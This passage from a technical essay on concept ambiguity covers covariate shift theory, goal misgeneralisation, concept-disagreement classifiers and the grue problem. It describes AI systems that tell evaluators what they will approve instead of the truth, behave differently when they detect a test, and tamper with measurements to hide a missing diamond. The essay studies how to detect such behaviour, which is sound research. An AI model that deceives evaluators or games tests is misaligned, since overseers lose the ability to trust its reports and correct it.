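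One of their examples uses points on a line. The labelled examples are the odd numbers from 1 to 11, all labelled "no". The new inputs are the even numbers from 0 to 10, and their correct label is always "yes". No number occurs in both sets, so no label changes and covariate shift holds. The two sets alternate, so any stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of each. The learner has to choose a cut-off, answering "yes" below it and "no" above it. A cut-off that fits all the odd numbers is wrong on at least five of the six even ones.

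A cleverer learner would do no better in the worst case. The even numbers might all be "yes" in one world and all "no" in another. If the learner receives the same labelled odd numbers and the same unlabelled even numbers in both worlds, it produces the same classifier. Its answer for each even number is right in exactly one of the two worlds, so its error rates on the even numbers sum to 1, and in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. Ben-David and colleagues extend this to random samples. They show that for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling consistent with the assumptions gives an error rate of at least one half, with probability at least one half.

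The similarity of the two settings is measured by a distance based on how often rules disagree. Any two rules the learner could choose disagree on some share of inputs in each setting, and the distance is twice the largest difference between those shares for any pair. If approval and benefit never disagree in the old setting but disagree on 30 per cent of inputs in the new one, the distance is at least 0.6, out of a maximum of 2. So the similarity assumption fails when two candidate concepts agree completely at first and often disagree later.

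For a simple class of rules, a tester can estimate this distance from unlabelled inputs alone. The tester would then know that something might go wrong, but not which concept is right. A large neural network can represent so many rules that some pair of them will usually agree on all the old inputs and disagree on most of the new ones. The distance will then be close to its maximum, which makes the guarantee useless.

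A natural remedy is to give more weight to the labelled examples that most resemble the new inputs. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label is "yes" up to 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "yes" again above 0.9. All the new inputs lie above 0.9. If a learner must predict "yes" below a single cut-off and "no" above it, the best cut-off for the old data is 0.7, which gets only the top tenth wrong. If the label above 0.9 is still "yes", this cut-off is wrong on every new input, while a learner that concentrates on the top tenth gets them all right. If the label there has changed to "no", the results are reversed. The available data are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine whether the extra weight will help or hurt.

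Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating an existing classifier's accuracy on new inputs is, in general, no easier than finding the right classifier for those inputs. Someone who knows everything about the labelled setting, and everything about the new inputs except their labels, can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if their assumptions leave a single possibility for how the new labels depend on the inputs. If two possibilities remain, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other, and they cannot tell from the data which accuracy is correct.

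A simplified version of one of their examples, with invented numbers, shows how much can depend on this. Half the patients at a clinic have flu. Ninety per cent of patients with flu cough, as do 30 per cent of those without it. A classifier that diagnoses flu whenever a patient coughs is right 80 per cent of the time. The next month, the share of patients who cough rises from 60 to 84 per cent, and no test results are available yet.

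One explanation is that flu has spread. If people with and without flu cough as often as before, 90 per cent of patients must now have flu, and the classifier's accuracy has risen to 88 per cent. Another is that local doctors have started sending the clinic more patients who cough. In that case, a patient who coughs is as likely to have flu as before, and accuracy has fallen to 77 per cent. A method that estimates accuracy correctly under one explanation gets it wrong under the other.

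In practice, estimates of a classifier's accuracy on new inputs can still be good. Using labelled data, Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of answers above it equals the classifier's accuracy. They then predict that its accuracy on new inputs will equal the share of answers above the same threshold. Across a wide range of altered images, their estimates were usually within about six percentage points of the true accuracy. They were worse when familiar categories contained new kinds of object. On four sets of such images, the best version of the method had average errors ranging from about 7 to 18 points with one network.

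The method also provably works in a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading feature, where the misleading feature matches the label in a share *q* of the labelled data. With a 5 per cent chance of failure, the guarantee requires about 880 labelled examples if *q* is 0.9, and about 88,000 if *q* is 0.99. If *q* is 1, no number is enough, because the method finds its threshold from examples in which the misleading feature does not match the label, and there are none.

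### Feedback during training

So far the learner has received a fixed set of data, but developers of advanced systems also train by feedback, in which an evaluator rewards some answers and not others. Friedl and colleagues analyse training by feedback with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of causes and effects that include the system's decisions and its reward. They model a change of conditions, such as a broken sensor, as an intervention on the graph. They call a system robustly capable over a set of conditions if it does as well as possible in all of them.

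Their first result concerns a training environment that is ambiguous between two objectives, meaning that the same behaviour is optimal for both. Suppose that in some new condition, every optimal way of pursuing the unintended objective does very badly by the intended one. Suppose also that the training strategy may return any system that is optimal in training. Then it may return one that pursues the unintended objective in the new condition. This is because a system that optimally pursues the unintended objective everywhere is also optimal for the intended objective in training, so the strategy may return it.

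Friedl and colleagues call this outcome *goal misgeneralisation*. The system keeps its skill but uses it to do something nobody wanted. For example, a system that learned to predict an engineer's opinion of computer code may predict that opinion extremely well for code with hidden faults.

They then apply this to honesty, and call a system honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable. The system gets a reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer the evaluator would give. This generalises the human simulator, since the evaluator could be a person, a machine or a combination of both.

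If the evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* in training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system can observe, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose 90 per cent of the code with a certain pattern is faulty, but the engineer passes 80 per cent of it. A system that recognises the pattern is rewarded 80 per cent of the time for answering "correct" and 20 per cent for answering "faulty", so the optimal answer is "correct", even though the system's best estimate is that the code is faulty.

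If the engineer passed only 30 per cent of this code, "faulty" would earn more reward, so the honest answer would be optimal despite the many mistakes. Frequent mistakes are not enough for the theorem to apply; they must be predictable enough that the wrong verdict is the most likely one in some recognisable kind of case. The theorem also requires the system to be exactly optimal. If learnable mistakes affect three training examples in 10,000, an honest system loses at most 0.03 per cent of the reward, and training could easily stop within that margin of the optimum.

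Their other theorem assumes instead that the evaluator is right about everything in training but would be wrong in at least one condition outside it. If the training strategy is indifferent between all systems that are robustly capable in training, it may return the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. This follows from the result about ambiguous objectives, because rewards based on truth and rewards based on the evaluator's opinion favour the same behaviour as long as the evaluator is right.

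Friedl and colleagues call a strategy "indifferent" between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may return either one. This definition assigns no probability to either outcome, so the theorem would hold whether nine training runs in ten produced the simulator or only one in a billion did. The theorem shows that developers cannot be certain which system they have from its behaviour in training, but it does not show that an honest system is unlikely.

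The theorem does not apply if developers know something that rules out the indifference it assumes. For instance, a strategy of training until a system reaches a certain level of skill favours systems that reach it over those that fall short. But the honest system and the simulator reach the same level in training, so this strategy does not favour either one. The developers would need some other reason to think that their method favours honesty.

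Several of the remaining assumptions make the developers' task easier, namely that the system and the developers describe the world with the same variables, that every question clearly refers to one of those variables, and that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world. The problem arises even with these assumptions, so removing them is unlikely to solve it. Other assumptions limit the theorem about learnable mistakes. It covers almost all environments with a single decision and a single reward, provided that the best behaviour depends on conditions and that the system's answer affects only its reward. Advice to a real user often affects other things, because the user may act on it.

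### Tests that a system can recognise

A tester who suspects that an assistant follows approval instead of benefit can ask it for a savings plan. This works only if the assistant treats the test like a real request. It may not, because a question that shows signs of being a test is a different input from the same question without them.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, models a system whose behaviour depends on the conversation so far and on a signal related to whether it is being evaluated. The signal could be a statement that this is a test or a style of question that testers tend to use. The theorem assumes that the tester observes a finite set of interactions, that the possible systems include some that respond to the signal, and that two of them behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test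 limited to those interactions can tell the two apart.

Santos-Grueiro describes this as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. Most of it follows from assuming that the two systems exist, and the rest from the earlier argument about identical records. The paper usefully adds that a test can cover every subject that will come up in real use and still miss the difference. In one example, a robot has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails along the bridge, but only half the real ones do. One robot takes the safe route whenever it detects plenty of guardrails, and otherwise takes a shortcut through the lava. Testing it on another thousand layouts with guardrails would not reveal the shortcut.

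The paper also proves a limit on how far behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Suppose the two are equally likely, and let *I* be the information, in natural units (nats), that the system's inputs carry about which one it is in. The probability of any given action can then differ between them by at most √(2*I*). If the inputs allow a correct guess 55 per cent of the time, *I* can be as low as about 0.005, which gives a limit of 10 percentage points. When a single yes-or-no clue allows a correct guess 90 per cent of the time, *I* is about 0.37 and the limit is 86 points.

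Even the lower figure may be too high for safety, because a system that never took a harmful action in testing could still take one in up to 10 per cent of real cases. That limit would fall to one in a thousand only if the clue were so weak that a system using it could correctly guess whether it was being tested only about 50.05 per cent of the time. The calculation has to cover everything in the input, including the task itself. If savings plans come up in real use but not in tests, a request for one reveals that it is not a test. The bound therefore also applies to an assistant that has learned approval and does not try to detect tests. It does not indicate how often real systems have such clues or act on them.

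### How far past behaviour narrows the possibilities

Two systems can differ in some new situations without differing in all of them, so past behaviour may still support some predictions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate which predictions it supports. They assume that a system chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to an internal model of the world, which an observer cannot see. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of each action under training conditions, which they call *grounding*. The observer can work out which models fit the data, and then which choices those models would lead to under new conditions.

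Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 and has learned the effects of both. In the data, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. The developers want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart. The table shows who recovers under each treatment in two models that both fit the data.

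| Type | Good blood pressure without the second drug? | Recovers in training: treatment 0 / 1 | With the second drug, model A: treatment 0 / 1 | With the second drug, model B: treatment 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| 2 | No | No / Yes | No / No | Yes / No |
| 3 | No | Yes / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| 5 | No | No / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
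| Share who recover | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

The models agree on every patient in training. With the second drug, the recovery rate under model A is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0, so an AI with model A would choose treatment 1. Under model B the rates are 0.4 and 0.8, so an AI with model B would choose treatment 0. The observer cannot tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has.

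The models agree about types 1 and 4 because those patients have good blood pressure anyway, so the second drug changes nothing for them. Types 2, 3 and 5 never have good blood pressure in the data, so the models can assign them any result. In the worst case for treatment 1, all three types recover on treatment 0 and none on treatment 1. The recovery rates are then 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0, so treatment 1 has an advantage of −0.4. Bellot and colleagues call this advantage the *preference gap*. In the worst case for treatment 0, the recovery rates are 0.2 for treatment 0 and 1 for treatment 1, so the gap for treatment 0 is −0.8. Since the minimum gap is negative for both treatments, the observer cannot rule out either choice.

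The result changes if good blood pressure was already common. Suppose that, among patients who have it, treatment 1 still cures all and treatment 0 still cures half. If a share *p* of training patients has good blood pressure, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 is 0.5*p* − (1 − *p*). The observed patients contribute 0.5*p*, and the rest could all do worse under treatment 1, which subtracts 1 − *p*.

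| Share of training patients with good blood pressure | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 | Highest possible advantage of treatment 1 | Can the observer rule out a treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.55 | Yes, treatment 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | No |
| Approaching 0 | −1 | 1 | No |

In this example, the observer can rule out treatment 0 once more than two thirds of training patients have good blood pressure. As that share approaches zero, the lower bound falls to −1, the lowest value possible whatever the data. Past behaviour then gives no information about the choice.

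The general theorem gives an exact condition for ruling out an action when an intervention fixes some variables at known values. If the condition fails for an action, two models fit all the observed behaviour, one in which the action is best and one in which it is not. Observing the system in more situations can narrow the range, for example in a trial where some patients already take the second drug. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and not what, the bound is −1 for every pair of actions, however large the record of past behaviour.

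The assumptions are demanding because real systems do not always choose the best action according to their own model, and the calculation needs data on every action in every kind of case. Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. When Bellot and colleagues allow the AI's model to be slightly wrong about the training data, the bounds in the medical example move from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88.

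They also consider an AI that has learned a proxy, where the developers measure health with a biomarker but the AI pursues its own measure of health. If the AI's measure agrees at least 90 per cent of the time when the biomarker indicates health, the bounds for the two treatments are −0.64 and −0.82. If the two measures are unrelated, both bounds fall to −1.

If the two measures agreed on every training patient, the bounds would return to −0.4 and −0.8, because the observed frequencies would be the same for both. The calculation already allows for any outcome for patients the data do not cover. So when 90 per cent of training patients had good blood pressure, an AI with a completely correlated proxy would still choose treatment 1, which would still be better for the patients. Complete correlation is most harmful when new conditions differ greatly from the old ones.

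## Classifier experiments in which two concepts are fully correlated

Ben-David and colleagues showed that unlabelled data from new conditions do not always reveal the right labels. A more modest aim is to learn both candidate concepts from such data and let a person choose between them. Researchers test this approach with datasets in which two features always agree on the labelled examples but sometimes disagree on the unlabelled ones.

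### Faces and words

Aligned AI, a company that Armstrong co-founded, built an image benchmark called HappyFaces. The labelled images follow Armstrong's toy case, with HAPPY written across every smiling face and SAD across every unsmiling one. The unlabelled images include all four combinations of expression and word. The task is to produce two classifiers, one that sorts by expression and one by word.

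The table shows an unlabelled set of 1,000 images with a mix rate of 0.1, so face and word conflict in one image in ten. It assumes each kind of conflict is equally common.

| Image | In the labelled set? | Number in the unlabelled set | Answer by expression | Answer by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, HAPPY | Yes | 450 | Happy | Happy |
| Not smiling, SAD | Yes | 450 | Sad | Sad |
| Smiling, SAD | No | 50 | Happy | Sad |
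| Not smiling, HAPPY | No | 50 | Sad | Happy |

A reader's comment under Aligned AI's announcement describes a simple way the unlabelled images could help. An algorithm sorts them into four groups by appearance. Two of the groups look like the labelled images, so their labels are known. If one of the remaining groups is "happy" and the other "sad", there are only two ways to assign those labels, one of which gives the expression classifier and the other the word classifier.

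Aligned AI scores the two classifiers on images with equal numbers of all four combinations. Two classifiers that both read the word would average 75 per cent, because they would get every word right and half the faces. When Aligned AI released the benchmark, its own method scored 92.5 per cent at a mix rate of 0.1 and averaged about 90 per cent over mix rates from 0 to 0.3. The average does not show how the method did at a mix rate of 0.

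### Three ways to make classifiers disagree

Separately trained networks tend to settle on the same feature, so training several of them is not enough to separate the two concepts. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) showed this in *Diversify and Disambiguate* with pictures of birds. In the labelled pictures, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. Two separately trained networks got 35 per cent accuracy on the combination of bird and background they handled worst. The paper's method, DivDis, got 82 per cent on its own worst combination.

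DivDis trains one network with several outputs, each acting as a classifier. Training fits all the classifiers to the labelled examples and reduces the *mutual information* between their predictions on the unlabelled examples. Mutual information measures how much knowing one classifier's prediction helps to predict another's, and it is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. If two classifiers each predict "happy" for half the images, independence means they disagree on half the images.

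D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, pushes for disagreement on every unlabelled image. It first trains one classifier in the usual way. It then trains another to fit the same labels, with an added penalty for each unlabelled image of

−ln[*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*],

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to "happy". The expression in square brackets is the probability that they disagree if each answers at random with its own probability. The penalty is zero when they are certain to disagree and grows without limit as they become certain to agree.

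Lee and colleagues object to Pagliardini and colleagues' method because a classifier can contradict another on every new image by using the same feature and reversing the answer. Pagliardini and colleagues reply that DivDis, Lee and colleagues' method, treats complete disagreement as no diversity, because mutual information is as high for two classifiers that always contradict each other as for two that always agree.

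DivDis and D-BAT both build in an assumption about how often the two classifiers disagree on the new data. At a mix rate of 0.1, the true expression and word classifiers disagree on 100 of 1,000 images. DivDis pushes for about 500 disagreements and D-BAT for 1,000, so both push the classifiers away from the true concepts. ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, assumes only that the mix rate is at least a chosen value.

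### How ACE chooses its disagreements

Suppose the user of ACE assumes a mix rate of at least *r* and has *N* unlabelled images. For each image, ACE multiplies the probability that classifier 1 gives to "sad" by the probability that classifier 2 gives to "happy". It picks the *k* images with the highest products, where *k* is *rN*/2 rounded down, and trains classifier 1 to output "sad" on them and classifier 2 to output "happy". It then does the same with the labels swapped. This training makes the two classifiers more confident about the images on which they already disagree most.

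Let ℓ₁(0) be −ln of the probability that classifier 1 gives to "sad", and ℓ₁(1) the same for "happy". Define ℓ₂ in the same way for classifier 2. The loss is

*S* + λ(*T*₀₁ + *T*₁₀),

where

- *S* is the average of ℓ₁(*y*) + ℓ₂(*y*) over the labelled images, with *y* the correct label;
- *T*₀₁ is the average of ℓ₁(0) + ℓ₂(1) over the *k* images chosen for "classifier 1 sad, classifier 2 happy";
- *T*₁₀ is the average of ℓ₁(1) + ℓ₂(0) over the *k* images chosen for the opposite disagreement;
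- λ sets the weight of the unlabelled images.

Unlabelled images that ACE does not select add nothing to the loss, so the classifiers can agree on them without penalty. Suppose 300 of 1,000 images have conflicting faces and words, 150 of each kind. When *r* is 0.1, ACE selects only 50 images for each kind of conflict, and all of them can be images on which the true concepts differ. When *r* is 0.5, it selects 250 for each kind, so at least 100 of each 250 must be images on which the true concepts agree.

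Daniels and colleagues prove when the true pair of concepts achieves the lowest possible loss on the unlabelled data under each method.

| Method | Disagreements it pushes for among 1,000 images | When the true pair has the lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | About 500, if each concept splits the images evenly | The concepts are independent on the new data |
| D-BAT | 1,000 | The concepts disagree on every new image |
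| ACE with *r* = 0.1 | At least 100, with 50 in each direction | Each kind of disagreement makes up at least 5 per cent of the new data |

Training may not find the true pair even if that pair has the lowest loss, because other pairs may have the same loss. In ordinary training on the labelled images, for example, the true pair also has the lowest loss, but so do two copies of the word classifier.

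### Results at mix rates from 0.1 to 1

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets. One was a set of points on a plane. Two joined handwritten digits to pictures of clothes or vehicles. The other three were the birds with matching backgrounds, photographs of faces in which hair colour matched gender, and pairs of sentences in which negation words appeared only when the sentences contradicted each other. For each dataset, they set the mix rate of the unlabelled data to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and trained each method three times.

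The score was the average accuracy on both concepts, compared with ordinary training. ACE with an assumed minimum of 0.1 did best when the mix rate was 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With an assumed minimum of 0.5, it did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above and poorly below that. DivDis reached its own best results at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as expected from their assumptions. D-BAT's typical scores were low throughout, probably because it depends on the first classifier learning one concept cleanly, and some of the datasets had no clearly simpler concept.

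These results show that a method can often recover two concepts that agreed on every labelled example, even if they disagree on only one new input in ten. However, Daniels and colleagues used the true test labels to decide which classifier to score on which concept. In practice, a person would have to supply those labels.

### When the mix rate is zero

Daniels and colleagues did not test a mix rate of zero, but the result follows from their loss. Suppose the 1,000 unlabelled HappyFaces images are 500 smiling faces with the word HAPPY and 500 unsmiling faces with the word SAD. ACE with *r* at 0.1 still chooses 50 images for each direction of disagreement and trains the classifiers to disagree on them. Because the expression and the word match in every image, all 100 disagreements are spurious.

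At a mix rate of zero, the true pair has a high loss. If each classifier gives 99 per cent probability to its own answer, then at a real mix rate of 0.1 the true pair gets all 100 chosen images right, and *T*₀₁ + *T*₁₀ is about 0.04. At zero, one of the two classifiers gives an answer that the loss counts as wrong on every chosen image, and the sum is about 9.2. The classifiers can reduce it to 0.04 by contradicting each other on any 100 images, as long as they still fit the labelled ones. They might do this by treating people with glasses differently, or photographs with a dark background. Whichever feature they use, one classifier's answer on those images matches neither the expression nor the word.

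Setting *r* to zero avoids the invented disagreements, but then the method chooses no unlabelled images, *T*₀₁ and *T*₁₀ disappear, and both classifiers learn from the labelled images alone. Any difference between them comes from their random starting points. This is the same as training two networks separately, which failed on the birds.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, included a mix rate of zero when they tested D-BAT and a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one at a time. In one dataset, each image joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck, and the vehicle was the intended concept. Both methods did no better than chance as the mix rate approached zero. They describe this as expected, since enforcing disagreement cannot separate two concepts that never disagree.

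They also used the photographs in which hair colour matched gender, and hair colour was the intended concept. The table shows the average accuracy for hair colour on test images.

| Mix rate of the unlabelled photographs | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Accuracy on the photographs fell but stayed well above 50 per cent. At a mix rate of zero, the unlabelled photographs contain no evidence that favours hair colour over gender. If the classifiers still followed hair colour to some extent, it must be because of what the network tends to learn by default, not because of the disagreement method.

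Training more classifiers does not solve the problem. On the birds, Benoit and colleagues increased the number of D-BAT classifiers from two to five, and the best one's accuracy on its hardest combination stayed at 57.1 per cent. They also prove that a large and varied set of classifiers can miss the intended concept completely. Suppose the correct answer for each of four new images is "yes". Seven classifiers could answer as follows, with Y for "yes" and N for "no":

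YNYN, YYNN, YNNY, NNNN, NYNY, NNYY, NYYN.

Any two of these agree on at most two images, so they are about as varied as a disagreement method could make them, yet none gets more than two images right. The same construction works for larger sets. For 1,024 images it gives 2,047 classifiers, none better than chance. Real networks are unlikely to produce exactly these answers, but the example shows that variety alone does not guarantee a classifier that beats chance. The training method also has to favour rules that people would recognise.

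### Whether validation loss could reveal a zero

Daniels and colleagues suggest choosing *r* by running ACE with many values and measuring the loss on held-out labelled and unlabelled examples. In theory, this loss stays about the same until *r* exceeds the true mix rate, then rises because the classifiers have to disagree on more examples than the concepts do. The user picks the highest value before the rise. The loss gave a very strong signal on two artificial image datasets and a moderate signal on two more realistic ones.

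At a mix rate of zero, every positive *r* is too high, so the validation loss should be high for all of them. There is good reason to expect this when the unlabelled images come from the same source as the labelled ones. If the classifiers disagree on 100 of 1,000 images where the two concepts agree, they give 100 wrong answers between them, an average error rate of 5 per cent each. If they follow a general rule in making these errors, they will make similar errors on held-out labelled images, which raises the validation loss. If they have only memorised which images to disagree on, they will not disagree on held-out unlabelled images, which also raises it.

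However, new data often come from a different source. Suppose the unlabelled photographs come from a new camera that makes every picture slightly darker. One classifier can follow the word on bright pictures and reverse its answer on some dark ones. It still fits every labelled image and reliably disagrees with the other classifier on held-out images from the new camera. The loss stays low, and the user infers a positive mix rate even though the face and word agree in every image. Pagliardini and colleagues report the same weakness in D-BAT, which fails when distinguishing the two datasets is easier than learning a new feature. Daniels and colleagues also warn that their classifiers may disagree because of unrelated features.

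The selection rule would also need to change. Daniels and colleagues pick the highest *r* whose loss is in the lowest fifth of measured losses, a threshold they chose knowing the test results. Such a rule only compares the values of *r* with one another, so it would return a positive value even if every value were too high. The loss at *r* = 0 cannot serve as a baseline because it has no disagreement terms.

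A high loss at every positive *r* would therefore be fair evidence that the unlabelled set contains no usable disagreement, but a low loss would be weak evidence that the two concepts of interest ever disagree. Even a correct finding of no disagreement would not rule out rare conflicts outside the sample, though developers could use it as a reason to look for different data before relying on either classifier.

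### Detecting tampered measurements

Disagreement methods have also been tested in a setting closer to the SmartVault. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text datasets in which several measurements can all indicate a good outcome that did not happen. In one dataset, each example is a short computer program that starts with a diamond in a vault. A protector and a robber then each run some code. Three measurements check how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether a printed list of the contents includes the word "Diamond".

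In a typical case of tampering, the robber removes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. Other lines of code have changed the vault so that it always reports a diamond's shine and prints "Diamond". All three measurements are positive, although the diamond is gone.

The dataset has 5,000 trusted programs, built only from actions that cannot falsify the measurements, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Among the untrusted programs, 40 per cent still have the diamond and pass all three measurements. Another 10 per cent pass all three even though the diamond is gone, and Roger and colleagues call these *fake positives*. All three measurements fail in 35 per cent and conflict in the remaining 15 per cent. The intended concept is whether the diamond is there, and the proxy is whether all the measurements are positive. The two are completely correlated on the trusted programs but disagree on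 about one in ten untrusted ones.

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on this dataset and a second one of stories in which an AI with a profit target sometimes plans to deceive its auditor. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen real success than to a randomly chosen fake one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Probing for evidence of tampering*, a method that Roger and colleagues had proposed, did best on both datasets, scoring 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within about 0.01 of that score on the diamonds. On the stories, ACE did worse than probing but much better than simple baselines, such as training only on the trusted examples. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

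The methods used different information. ACE and DivDis learned from the labeled trusted examples and the text of the untrusted ones, and ignored the untrusted measurements. Probing used those measurements to train a simple classifier that distinguishes untrusted examples with conflicting measurements from trusted examples. Conflicting measurements are a sign that someone tried to tamper and only partly succeeded. The classifier's inputs are the activations of a language model trained to predict measurements, so probing is not an input-only test.

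For ACE, Daniels and colleagues kept only one of the two disagreement terms in the loss, because tampering in these datasets hides a missing diamond and never makes a real one look missing. When the classifiers disagree, the one that answers "no diamond" must therefore be following the intended concept. The user can tell which classifier to keep without any new labels, but only because people already know how tampering works.

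If nobody had yet tampered successfully, the untrusted data would contain no fake positives, and ACE would have no real disagreement to learn from. Probing might still work, because its classifier learns from failed attempts. Roger and colleagues found that it stayed accurate on the diamonds across the range of fake-positive rates they tried. The classifier would have to generalise from partial to complete tampering, which depends on the model representing the two similarly. If the AI never left a failed attempt, the classifier would have nothing to learn from. Daniels and colleagues suggest that methods like theirs may be more useful in that situation, provided that the data contain some successful tampering.

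### Making the missing images

In the formal definitions behind DivDis, Lee and colleagues treat any two functions that agree on every unlabelled example as the same function. This is reasonable for a method meant to do well on data like the unlabelled set, because the choice between the two functions matters only when someone later uses the classifier on other data.

A similar limit applies when several AI judges score the same answer. Suppose an answer deserves 4 out of 10, and three judges give it 6.9, 7 and 7.1. Their scores are as far apart as if they had given 3.9, 4 and 4.1. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that disagreement among judges cannot reveal an error they all share, unless there is an outside reference or a further assumption about their errors. Likewise, comparing a word classifier with an expression classifier on images where the two always match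 gives the same result whichever concept the developers intended.

Writing SAD across a smiling face easily solves the HappyFaces problem, because the text and the expression then conflict. Suppose instead that colour and shape predict the label equally well in training, and one classifier has learned colour. Pagliardini and colleagues proved that D-BAT's second classifier will learn shape if the unlabelled data cover the combinations missing from training. Their proof depends on having inputs in which colour and shape conflict.

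Unlabelled images can help even when they differ from the images the classifier will eventually face. In one experiment, Pagliardini and colleagues used labelled images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of a coat or a dress, and the digit always matched the garment. Their unlabelled images joined the same digits to other kinds of clothing. Accuracy on new pictures of coats and dresses rose from 53 per cent with ordinary training to 89 per cent with the unlabelled images. When they used cars and trucks instead of clothes, and unlabelled images of frogs, cats and other things, accuracy rose only from 50 to 58 per cent.

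The experimenters could make these images because they had built the correlation themselves and knew which two parts to recombine. A tester who does not suspect a proxy would not know which parts to choose.

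## What decides which concept is learned when the data do not

The classifiers that Benoit and colleagues trained tended to learn hair colour rather than gender even when nothing in the photographs favoured it, so the preference came from the learning method. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning method learn one concept rather than another that fits the training data equally well. It can come from the network's design, the training procedure or what the model learned earlier.

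### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example. An object is *grue* if it is green and first observed before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and not observed before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims predict different colours for an emerald first observed after *t*.

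Goodman argued that whether green is simpler than grue depends on which words are basic. If "green" and "blue" are basic, the definition of grue needs two colours and a date. But let *bleen* mean blue if someone first observes the object before *t*, and otherwise green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if first observed before *t*, otherwise bleen", so to them green would be the complicated colour.

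Goodman concluded that people favour green only because it is entrenched in their habits of classification. Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that those habits might be an accident of history. The philosopher W. V. Quine was more optimistic. He argued that evolution shaped human perception to notice properties that helped people's ancestors survive, which gives people some reason to trust their sense of similarity. A neural network has a different history, so this argument gives less reason to trust its sense of similarity.

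Learning theory shows that a preference for simple rules can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose the correct rule is one of *H* candidates, and a learner finds a candidate that fits *m* random examples. Leslie Valiant proved in 1984 that if *m* is at least ln(*H*/*d*)/*e*, then with probability at least 1 − *d* this candidate is wrong on at most a fraction *e* of future inputs. With *e* at 0.01 and *d* at 0.05, about 1,700 examples are enough to choose among the roughly one million rules that take 20 bits to write down. For rules of 100 bits, about 7,200 are enough.

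The theorem assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the examples, but emeralds first seen after *t* come from a different source. The green rule and the grue rule both satisfy the theorem because neither makes a mistake on emeralds seen before *t*.

Complexity theory offers a partial reply to Goodman's point about language. People who have only "grue" and "bleen" can define green and blue once, then use those words in any rule. Changing the basic vocabulary therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits to any rule, however long. These extra bits hardly matter for very long rules, but they are the entire difference in length between the rules for green and grue.

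In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) looks for the difference between green and grue in measurement instead of language. A direct measurement gives a value with a single range of error around it. A thermometer might read 20 degrees, give or take one, but it never reads "either about 20 or about 30". Suppose *t* is midnight, and someone finds a green emerald at about midnight by a clock accurate to within a minute. In ordinary terms, the result is a single range, since the emerald is green and was found between 11:59 and 12:01. In Goodman's terms, the result splits into two, because the emerald is grue if it was found before midnight and bleen if it was found after.

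Someone could build a device that reports grue directly, but it would have to either give a wider range of error, which makes the grue theory less accurate, or rely on some new measurable quantity, which makes the theory longer. Scorzato defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest formulation, counting only formulations that are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. Under this definition, renaming the colours cannot make grue as simple as green.

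The argument is meant to describe how scientists choose between theories, not to prove that the theories they choose will hold in future. Applying it to an AI assistant might even favour the wrong concept. A learner that preferred directly measurable concepts would have a reason to learn approval, because a click of approval is easy to measure directly, while benefit over six years has to be worked out from many other measurements.

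A rule that changes at a certain date is also less far-fetched for a language model than for a mineralogist, because the model can often distinguish events it learned about in training from later ones.

### What networks find simple

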